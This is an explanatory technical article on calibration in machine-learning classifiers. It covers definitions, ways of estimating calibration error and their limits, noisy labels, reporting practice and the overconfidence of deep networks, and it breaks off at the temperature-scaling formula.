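# Calibration as a measure of predictive uncertainty in machine learning, and what it cannot distinguish

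## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the probabilities for one input add up to one. Given an X-ray of an injured wrist, it might output 0.7 for "needs a cast" and 0.3 for "needs none". Such a classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of all the wrists that receive 0.7 for "needs a cast", about 70% need one.

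Neural networks usually produce these numbers with a last step called softmax, which rescales raw scores so that they are positive and sum to one. The results have the form of probabilities but may not match real frequencies. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) treats whether they do as the key question in evaluating such classifiers.

Calibration matters for decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule. If the forecast is miscalibrated, the rule may be a bad one.

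### From weather forecasts to machine learning

Meteorologists checked forecasts in this way long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table from Hallenbeck (1920) that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, or 23%, which is about right. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. Researchers now plot predicted probability against observed frequency in a reliability diagram. In 1950 Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler found that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

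In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid described calibration in terms of a forecaster's long-run record. For example, 30% of the events to which the forecaster gives a 30% probability should occur. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability (a "coherent" one), and who forecasts day by day and learns each outcome, must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. No realistic forecaster is that sure, and Dawid counted the result against the theory of coherence. In practice, even a coherent forecaster's predictions need to be checked against outcomes.

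Zadrozny and Elkan extended calibration to classifiers with several classes in 2002. Findings on neural networks have since changed more than once. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found them reasonably calibrated in 2005, Guo and colleagues found the networks of 2017 poorly calibrated, and Minderer and colleagues argued in 2021 that newer networks were calibrated. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues recount this history in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022).

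### The true conditional distribution

Judging whether 0.7 was the right number for one particular scan requires something to compare it with. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the true conditional distribution, f*(x), which gives the actual probabilities of the labels given the input x. With two classes, coded 1 and 0, f*(x) can be written as a single number, the probability that the label is 1. If 65% of all scans with exactly these pixel values came from wrists that needed a cast, f*(x) would be 0.65.

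We never observe f*(x). A data set contains labels drawn from it, usually one per input, and one label reveals very little about it. A scan labeled "cast" is compatible with an f*(x) of 0.05, 0.65 or 0.99; the label rules out only zero. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, make the point with a meteorologist who gives a 0.7 chance of rain. One day's weather cannot prove that forecast right or wrong. But if the meteorologist gives the same forecast on D days, we can check whether it rained on about 0.7D of them. Individual predictions are thus harder to check than the output of a task such as sorting a list, which, as Gopalan and Hu note, has a well-defined notion of a correct result.

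The value of f*(x) also depends on which inputs x includes. Adding the patient's age to the scan may change the true probability, even though the wrist is the same. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that even gambling odds depend on what information is used. Each face of a twenty-sided die has a 1/20 chance only if we ignore the details of the throw, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that predicted roulette better than the standard odds. Dawid had similar doubts about a "true" probability of rain, since forecasters might disagree about which days count as identical. So f*(x) is the true probability of the label only relative to a chosen set of inputs.

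### Calibration for two classes

Since nobody can compare a prediction with f*(x) input by input, calibration makes the comparison for groups. Write f(x) for the probability that a classifier gives to class 1, X for a randomly drawn input and Y for its label. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

In words: take all the inputs for which the output is p, and the fraction of them with label 1 must be p. These inputs form a level set, the set of all inputs to which the model gives the same prediction and which it therefore does not tell apart. Each member has its own f*(x), and the fraction of 1s in the level set is the average of those values:

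P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = E[f*(X) | f(X) = p],

where E stands for the average. An output of 0.7 is calibrated if every scan in the level set has an f*(x) of 0.7. It is equally calibrated if half of them have 0.6 and the other half 0.8. The condition constrains the average over the level set and no single member of it.

Two forecasters can give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day and both be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu explain this using level sets, which are the groups of days that receive the same forecast. The day belongs to one group under the first forecaster and a different group under the second, and it rains on 60% of the days in the first group and 30% of the days in the second.

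It also means that there are many possible calibrated classifiers. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that a classifier is calibrated if it groups the inputs by any rule and outputs, for each input, the true label frequencies of its group. If the rule keeps every input separate, the output is f*(x). If it puts all inputs into one group, every patient gets the overall average, which is calibrated but gives a doctor no information specific to that patient. Calibration therefore differs from accuracy, and a classifier can have either one without the other.

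Gopalan and Hu restate the definition as a test of whether labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities can be distinguished from the real ones. If the classifier is calibrated, a person who sees only the predictions and the labels cannot distinguish them, but a person who also sees the inputs may well be able to.

Trained classifiers are seldom perfectly calibrated, so practitioners report how far off they are. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency.

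### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a classifier predicts a list of probabilities, and it matters whether one checks the whole list or only the highest probability. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. It outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for one patient's image and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) for another's. The highest probability is 0.5 both times, but the predicted probability of grade 3 or 4 is 0.2 for the first patient and 0.4 for the second, which may affect the choice of therapy.

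Three definitions are in common use. They differ in which inputs they put into one group:

- Top-label calibration groups inputs by their highest probability s, whichever class it belongs to. The predicted class ŷ must be right in a fraction s of the group: P(Y = ŷ | max f(X) = s) = s.
- Classwise calibration takes each class k separately and groups inputs by the probability s that they receive for it. Class k must occur in a fraction s of the group: P(Y = k | f_k(X) = s) = s.
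- Full calibration, which many authors call canonical, groups inputs by the whole list q. Every class must occur as often as its entry in the list: P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = q_k for all k.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a simple example of a classifier that has top-label calibration but not classwise or full calibration. The classifier predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for every input, while the classes occur with frequencies (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Top-label calibration holds because the predicted class, the first, has a stated probability of 0.4 and occurs 40% of the time. Classwise and full calibration fail because the other two classes each have a stated probability of 0.3, but the second occurs 50% of the time, making it the most common class, and the third only 10%.

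Checking every class separately is still not enough. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct a classifier that makes the following six predictions equally often:

| Prediction | Predicted class | True class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | first | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | first | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | second | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | second | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
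| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | third | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | third | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

The first class receives a probability of 0.3 in the fourth and fifth rows, where its true frequencies are 0.4 and 0.2, which average to 0.3. The same agreement holds for every other class and value, so the classifier passes the classwise test. It also passes the top-label test, because its highest probability is always 0.6 and the predicted class is right 60% of the time on average. Yet in none of the six rows do the predicted probabilities all match the true frequencies.

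Full calibration implies both classwise and top-label calibration, but neither of those implies the other. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, state a theorem that classwise calibration guarantees top-label calibration. A small example in Silva Filho and colleagues contradicts it. Each class in the example's 40 cases occurs exactly as often as its probabilities imply, but in the 20 cases where the highest probability is 0.4, the predicted class is right only 7 times, or 35%. Resin and colleagues' hierarchy of calibration types agrees with the counterexample.

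Papers use different names for these conditions. Guo and colleagues called the top-label condition "perfect calibration", and others call it confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label" for a stricter version that groups inputs by the predicted class as well as by its probability. To explain why, they give the example of a patient who is told that a certain disease is 60% likely. Under the looser version, the 60% may be an average over patients with different predicted diagnoses, some of which are right 20% of the time and others always. Gupta and Ramdas found the same effect in a standard image-recognition network tested on photographs of ten kinds of object. Among predictions with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy almost exactly matched the average top probability of 0.545, but it was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when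 it predicted another.

Even with two classes, the looser version is weaker than the definition given earlier, because it pools "cast, 70%" with "no cast, 70%". If the first is right 90% of the time and the second 50%, and both are equally common, the pooled accuracy is 70%, which matches the stated confidence. For two classes, only the classwise and full conditions are equivalent, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe all three as equivalent.

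People use the weaker forms of calibration because the full form is so hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of labelled examples needed to tell a fully calibrated classifier from a badly miscalibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas consider this check infeasible from four or five classes on. The weaker forms leave small probabilities unchecked, and Gruber and Buettner warn of a false sense of security, since a doctor may have to act on an aggressive cancer even when it is not the most likely diagnosis.

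### Total uncertainty, data noise and model ignorance

A prediction of 0.7 leaves some doubt about the label, and a prediction of 0.5 leaves more. The usual measure of that doubt is entropy. For predicted probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, it is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

in units of bits. A 50% prediction between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two classes allow. A 90% prediction has 0.47 bits, and a prediction of 100% has none. With three classes the maximum is 1.58 bits, and the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) comes close to it at 1.57.

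Total uncertainty is all the uncertainty in a prediction about the label, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities is one way to measure it. A surgeon who has only a 50% prediction for a wrist faces one bit of total uncertainty, whatever the reason for the 50%.

A prediction can be uncertain for two sorts of reason. The first is data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even for someone who knew f*(x) exactly but had only the available inputs. In Widmann and colleagues' tumour example, experienced pathologists may disagree about the grade of the same image, and no amount of training data would remove that disagreement. Ahdritz and colleagues measure data noise by the entropy of f*(x), so a scan with an f*(x) of 0.9 has 0.47 bits of data noise regardless of how good the classifier is.

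Model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about f*(x) that more data or a better model could reduce. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, imagines a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It fails on many cats, and the remedy is more pictures of cats. Ignorance can also come from using a type of model that is too simple to represent f*(x), however many examples it is trained on.

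Valdenegro-Toro treats total uncertainty as the sum of data noise and model uncertainty, though researchers dispute exactly where the line between them runs. An ambiguous scan may call for another kind of examination, while model uncertainty calls for more training or a human reader instead of the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a scan 50% and its record shows that it is calibrated. Can anyone tell from that record whether the 50% comes from noise in the data or from model uncertainty, and if not, what other evidence could show it?

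## How is calibration error measured, and how far can the number be trusted?

The exact ECE of a two-class classifier f is

ECE(f) = E |P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)|,

which is the gap between the prediction and the label frequency in its level set, averaged over all inputs. For top-label calibration, the highest probability (the "confidence") takes the place of f(X), and a correct prediction takes the place of Y = 1.

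Computing this requires the label frequency of every level set. But a neural network may output 0.7013 for one scan and 0.7014 for the next and never repeat a value, so a test set often has only one label per level set. Practitioners therefore group predictions that are close together.

### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

A reliability diagram plots a classifier's accuracy against its confidence, using labelled cases from outside its training data. Predictions are grouped by confidence into intervals, called bins, that divide the range from 0 to 1. Each point shows the fraction of correct predictions in a bin against their average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration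 of Machine Learning Models* that the diagram can mislead when some bins hold very few cases.

Binned ECE condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, with average confidence conf_b and a fraction acc_b correct, then

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Take 100 predictions, of which 60 have a confidence of 0.95 and 40 have a confidence of 0.65:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
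|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With one bin for each confidence level, the binned ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. With a single bin, the average confidence is 0.83 and the fraction correct is 0.79, so the binned ECE is 0.04. The classifier is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.65, and these opposite errors partly cancel when they share a bin.

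Some researchers report a signed version without the absolute value, so a negative result indicates overconfidence. Here it is −0.04 with either set of bins, because the signed gaps always add up to overall accuracy minus average confidence. Opposite errors then cancel between bins as well as within them, and Sumler and colleagues advise using the signed version only alongside the ordinary one.

Others average the squared gaps, which gives 0.007 in the example, or 0.084 after taking the square root. A reader who mistakes one scale for the other will badly misjudge the classifier's calibration.

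### What the bins do to the result

Binning can lower the measured calibration error, as in the single-bin result of 0.04. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can never raise it. For any choice of bins, the paper constructs a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. The classifier's predictions are much too high for half of each bin and much too low for the other half, so the errors cancel within the bin.

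Using too few bins can also hide calibration error in practice. In one experiment, researchers took an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recalibrated it by adjusting its probabilities after training. On 25,000 test images, they measured a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

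Finer bins, however, hold fewer cases each, which biases the measured error upward. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the fraction correct in a small bin will differ from the average confidence by chance, and ECE counts the absolute value of each difference as error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier had made the 100 predictions in the table, its two-bin ECE would be 0.037 on average and would reach 0.08 or more about 5% of the time.

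Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, calculated the true calibration error from the curves, and then tried each estimator on artificial test sets drawn from the same curves. The bias grew as the true error shrank and was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. Much of the difference between two well-calibrated classifiers' scores may therefore be noise.

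In their simulations, equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased results than equal-width bins. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and using 15 of them is the most common choice. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases. Image classifiers tend to be very confident, so equal-width binning puts most cases into the top bin and leaves few in the others.

Theory offers some guidance on the number of bins. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the expected difference between binned and exact ECE. With B equal-width bins and n test cases, it is at most

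(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term is the error from pooling different predictions, and it shrinks as bins are added. The second is the error from having few cases per bin, and it grows. The bound assumes that the true label frequency changes with the prediction at a rate of at most L. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of n, the number of test cases, and the bound then shrinks at the same rate, so eight times as many cases allow twice as many bins and halve the bound. For L = 1 and 10,000 test cases, the bound is lowest at about 49 bins, where it equals 0.12. This is a worst case, and the actual difference may be far smaller, but 0.12 is larger than most of the calibration errors people want to measure.

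Futami and Fujisawa conclude that binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exact value, because pooling lowers the result and chance raises it. The number of bins can also change the conclusions. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting classifiers, shows that going from 8 to 10 bins visibly alters the reliability diagram of a breast cancer classifier. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which the number of bins affected which of two models looked better calibrated.

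### Correcting for chance

Meteorologists devised a correction for the part of the error due to chance. In each bin, the squared gap is too large on average by the sampling variance of the fraction correct. The debiased estimator calculates that variance from the data and subtracts it. In the worked example, it lowers the average squared gap from 0.007 to about 0.0036, so chance accounts for roughly half of the apparent squared error. The gap of 0.05 at a confidence of 0.65 is smaller than the typical chance deviation for 40 cases.

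The debiased estimator still uses bins, so it estimates the binned error and misses errors that cancel within a bin. But it requires fewer test cases as the number of bins grows. Kumar and colleagues proved that its requirement grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimator's grows in proportion to the number of bins. Going from 1 bin to 100 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 10 instead of 100.

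Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which chooses the number of bins from the data. Their estimator uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which the fraction correct still rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that a classifier is more accurate when it is more confident. For ten image classifiers, they tested which estimators would lead someone to choose the best of several recalibration methods, as judged by a more careful estimate of the true error. The new estimator led to the best method for seven of the ten classifiers, and ordinary binned ECE for three. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, however, the debiased estimator had less bias than the new one.

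### A jump in the exact ECE

Better estimators cannot solve every problem, because even the exact ECE can change sharply when the predictions barely change. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of 0, because half of the labels at that prediction are 1. If the outputs shift by just 0.001, to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, each prediction is compared with the label of only one input, and the ECE rises to 0.499.

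Binned ECE is no more stable here. It is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both predictions fall into the middle bin, and 0.499 with an even number, because a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them.

The same sensitivity makes exact ECE impossible to estimate in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) makes this precise for squared ECE. If a classifier's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any number of test cases, the worst-case gap between the estimator's average result and the true value is at least 0.125. This is because the label frequency could in principle vary too rapidly between neighbouring predictions for any test set to show it. An estimator must therefore assume that similar predictions have similar label frequencies, give only a one-sided bound, or measure something other than ECE.

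### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues chose to measure something else. Their distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min E |f(X) − g(X)|, taken over all perfectly calibrated classifiers g.

For the classifier that outputs 0.499 and 0.501, the nearest calibrated classifier outputs 0.5 for both inputs, so the distance between them is 0.001. For a neural network that rarely repeats an output, ECE probably overstates this distance greatly.

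A model's distance from calibration is hard to determine because it depends on which inputs could form a group, and nearly all calibration measures use only the predictions and labels. Błasiok and colleagues proved that predictions and labels can determine this distance only up to a square. For example, the same predictions and labels may be compatible with a distance on the order of 0.1 and with one on the order of 0.01.

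Calibration distance is hard to compute even with access to the inputs. Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works. If the distance is calculated on a sample instead, on the order of 1/ε³ cases are enough to avoid overestimating it by more than ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about a million cases, up to a constant factor. Estimating the distance accurately in both directions takes a number of cases that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is too many to collect for images.

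Several cheaper measures approximate the distance. One is the smooth calibration error, which multiplies each residual (label minus prediction) by a weight w that depends on the prediction, and takes the largest average that any permitted w can produce:

smCE(f) = max E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))].

The weight w must stay between −1 and 1 and can't change by more than the prediction does. Without this second limit, the result would be the ECE. In the two-input example, w could jump from −1 at 0.499 to +1 at 0.501, giving an error of 0.499. With the limit, w can change by only 0.002 between the two predictions, and the smooth calibration error is 0.0005. The smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration compatible with the predictions and labels. Estimating it to within ε takes 1/ε² test cases, up to a constant factor, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

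Kernel calibration error multiplies the two residuals of every pair of cases, gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions, averages the weighted products and takes the square root. The formula for the weights is called the kernel. Błasiok and colleagues proved that with the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the difference between the predictions, the measure tracks the distance from calibration. With the more familiar Gaussian kernel, a value near zero does not guarantee a comparably small distance.

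Researchers who keep using bins can add the bin width to the binned ECE to get an upper bound on the distance from calibration, apart from sampling error. This bound is crude. With ten equal-width bins and a binned ECE of 0.02, for example, the distance is only known to be at most 0.12.

SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, replaces the bins of a reliability diagram with a smooth curve. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method averages the residuals of neighbouring predictions with Gaussian weights, which are reflected at 0 and 1 to prevent distortion at the ends of the range. It automatically sets the smoothing width equal to the calibration error that width produces, so a badly calibrated classifier gets more smoothing than a well calibrated one. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random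 resamples of the test set, estimates the uncertainty of the result.

Smoothing does not guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error. Among the estimators Roelofs and colleagues tested, an earlier smoothed one had the least bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers but by far the most for realistic ones. Its smoothing rule had worked well on artificial data that was quite different from the outputs of real networks.

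### Comparing neighbours, and testing for calibration

Chatterjee and Barber keep ECE as the target but estimate it without bins. They sort the test cases by prediction, multiply each case's residual (label minus prediction) by the next one's, and average the products. Suppose two neighboring cases both have a prediction of 0.7, and 80% of all cases with this prediction have label 1. Each residual is 0.1 on average. Because the two labels vary independently, the product of the residuals averages 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is the squared gap. Squaring a single residual would overestimate the squared gap on average, because the label's random variation would be squared too.

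Neighbours in the list have only approximately the same prediction, so the average value of the result, called rankECE, is somewhat below the squared ECE and never above it. If the gap between label frequency and prediction does not fluctuate wildly, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The random error shrinks more slowly. With 10,000 cases, the result is guaranteed to lie within about 0.03 of its average with 95% probability. This guarantee alone is too weak to confirm that a classifier is well calibrated, because a calibration error of 0.02 is only 0.0004 on the squared scale.

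An easier task is to test whether a classifier could be perfectly calibrated. A hypothesis test calculates how large an error a perfectly calibrated classifier might show by chance, and rejects calibration if the observed error is larger. For the 100 predictions in the worked example, the observed error of 0.08 is right at the threshold for the usual 5% significance level, so the evidence against calibration is borderline.

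Chatterjee and Barber derive a test from rankECE that limits false alarms at any sample size, but this guarantee makes the test less sensitive to miscalibration. With 10,000 predictions close to 0.5 and a 5% limit on false alarms, the test rejects calibration only when rankECE exceeds about 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.10. For predictions close to 0.95, where labels vary less, the corresponding error is about 0.045. They also provide a test that is valid only for large samples.

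Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often tests with binned estimators miss a real calibration error. They set the false-alarm rate to 5% and had the true label frequency rise smoothly with the prediction. The tests needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they reliably detected only errors above 10%. A small study that "finds no evidence of miscalibration" may therefore have had little chance of finding any. But with a very large test set, a test will reject a model as miscalibrated because of errors too small to matter.

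### Learning the correction

A more recent approach treats measuring calibration error as a prediction problem. If a classifier's probabilities can be improved using only those probabilities, the classifier was not calibrated, and the size of the possible improvement measures the error. This approach previously worked only for squared error and similar measures, but *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the ordinary ECE.

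For two classes, the procedure splits the test set into five parts and uses four of them to train a recalibration function, which takes the classifier's prediction as input and outputs a better one. For each example in the fifth part, it records the label minus the classifier's prediction if the function gives a higher probability than the classifier did, and the classifier's prediction minus the label if the function gives a lower one. It repeats this for each of the five parts and averages all the recorded differences.

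In the worked example, a good recalibration function lowers 0.95 and raises 0.65. If the 60 predictions at 0.95 were calibrated, 57 would be correct. Only 51 were, so they contribute 6. For the 40 predictions at 0.65, the expected number is 26 and the actual number was 28, so they contribute 2. The total is 8 out of 100, or 0.08. If the function wrongly lowered 0.65 as well, those 40 predictions would contribute −2 instead, and the total would be 4, or 0.04. Mistakes in the function can only reduce the expected result, so V-ECE is, on average, a lower bound on the true ECE, as long as the function is fitted on different cases from those used to score it.

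The example also shows that the function only has to give the direction of the correction, that is, whether the right probability is higher or lower than the stated one. This makes ordinary ECE easier to estimate than squared error, which also depends on the size of the correction.

Berta and colleagues compared estimators on realistic data with a known calibration error. To create the data, they took the predictions of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers on real tabular data, trained a separate model to estimate the label probabilities from those predictions, and drew new labels from these probabilities. Test sets ranged from 915 to 10,177 cases. With several classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators and exceeded the true value in 5 to 10% of trials, compared with 99% for the one existing multiclass method tested.

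With two classes, the advantage was small. For ordinary ECE, a variant of V-ECE with a simpler recalibration function came first, and the standard version was statistically tied with binned ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. Most methods that fit and score on the same cases gave estimates that were too high in 69 to 98% of trials, but some of them did better than V-ECE at ranking classifiers from best to worst calibrated.

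V-ECE requires no minimum number of cases, but with little data the recalibration function misses more of the error. In the benchmark, the typical estimate was 84% of the true ECE for two classes and 72% for several. For squared error, it was only 37% and 30%. A low V-ECE is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than a high V-ECE is of miscalibration. Verifying full calibration takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes, but the method can still be used with many classes because it can reveal an error without being able to rule one out. The benchmark is limited because its "true" errors come from a fitted model and many of its two-class classifiers were already almost perfectly calibrated.

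### When the test labels are wrong

Every estimator so far relies on correct test labels, but in medicine and crowdsourcing the labels are often judgments by people who make mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to each wrist scan in a group, and 80% of the scans show a fracture. If the annotator misses 20% of real fractures and sees a fracture in 10% of healthy wrists, the share of scans labelled "fracture" will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. The classifier will then look overconfident by 0.14, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

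Adding more scans does not remove the bias, because the new labels are subject to the same kind of error. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that a majority vote may not remove it either. If three such annotators erred independently, their majority vote would label 72% of the group as fractures, which still leaves a false gap of 0.08.

If the annotator's error rates are known, a simple correction works. Let a be the probability that the annotator labels a healthy wrist "fracture" and b the probability of that label for a broken one. Hanada and Futami replace each label A, coded 1 or 0, with (A − a)/(b − a). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a "fracture" label becomes 1.29 and a "no fracture" label becomes −0.14. Neither is a possible label for a single scan, but their average over the group is 0.8, the group's true fracture rate. The usual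 formula for binned ECE is then applied to the corrected labels.

The annotators' error rates are usually unknown, but one can estimate them from the pattern of agreement among three or more annotators who label the same cases. Two annotators can be enough if the share of fractures differs between cases with high and low predictions. The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that, among scans with the same true label, mistakes are equally common at every predicted probability. A faint fracture that every annotator misses violates the first assumption, and also the second if the classifier gives such scans low probabilities. The method also assumes that each case has one true label, which is doubtful where experts disagree because the image is ambiguous.

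If the assumptions hold, the error of the estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, as it does with correct labels. The estimate is much less precise when annotators do only slightly better than chance, because b − a is then close to zero and the corrected labels become very large.

Recalibrating on labels that contain errors can make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami added simulated annotator errors to US census income data and recalibrated several classifiers on the result. Fitting to the noisy labels raised the average ECE, measured against the original labels, from 0.066 to 0.092, while fitting to corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. They also tested real annotators, using photographs that three people had each classified. Recalibrating to the average human label improved calibration measured against those labels but worsened it against the reference labels, so someone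 with only the human labels would have seen only the improvement.

### What to report with a calibration error

A bare statement such as "the ECE is 0.03" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge it. A useful report includes:

- The type of calibration (top-label, classwise or full) and whether the error is absolute, squared or root-mean-square.
- The estimator and its settings. For binned ECE, these are the number of bins and how their boundaries were set, preferably with results for several numbers of bins.
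- The number of test cases and an interval for sampling error. An interval from bootstrapping does not remove bias, so the report should also give the score that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get. One can find it by drawing new labels from the classifier's own probabilities many times and recomputing the error each time.
- The direction of the error, since overconfidence and underconfidence have different consequences. V-ECE can estimate the two parts separately.
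- The origin of the test cases and their labels, including how many people labelled each case and how often they disagreed.

Naming the calibration measure matters even when the aim is only to improve a classifier, because the best-calibrated network can differ from one measure to another. In *Decoupling of neural network calibration measures*, Wolf, Balaji and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a network that labels road scenes, using temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant. The constant that gave the lowest ECE did not give the smallest area between the reliability curve and the diagonal. Most predictions were very confident, so the highest-confidence bin dominated the ECE, while the area depended on the whole range of confidence.

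A classifier that predicts the overall average for every input has a calibration error of zero, so calibration error should be reported with a measure of how informative the predictions are, such as accuracy or a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing sharpness, which reflects how well the predictions separate the cases, in the reliability diagram. It found that it was much harder to tell which of two recalibration methods was preferable when they were plotted with SmoothECE, which leaves sharpness out.

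## How well calibrated are trained classifiers and language models?

The best-known evidence that deep networks can be overconfident comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared an old design with a newer one, both trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, the older design with 5 layers, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The newer one, a 110-layer ResNet, was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Its top-label ECE, measured with 15 bins, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the other image and text classifiers in the study had an ECE between 4 and 10%.

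Calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider, and as their designers relied less on weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because they are trained to minimize the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident, but the extra confidence is often unjustified on new examples. One ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test data was getting worse.

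Carrell and colleagues tracked this process in a network trained on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks. Early in training, its ECE on test images was below 0.05, although it misclassified more than 20% of them. By the end, it made almost no errors on the training images and gave every prediction a confidence near 100%. Its test ECE had risen almost to its test error. This is expected because a classifier that gives every prediction 100% confidence and is wrong 5% of the time has an ECE of 0.05.

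Across several network designs, ECE on the training data stayed close to zero, and the gap between test and training ECE was no larger than the gap between test and training error. A network that does about as well on new data as on its training data should therefore be well calibrated. Carrell and colleagues present this as an empirical pattern with exceptions. This pattern helps explain why studies from different years disagreed, because the networks they examined overfitted to different degrees.

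### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy. Before softmax, temperature scaling divides the raw score, or logit, z_k of every class by one positive constant T, the temperature:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

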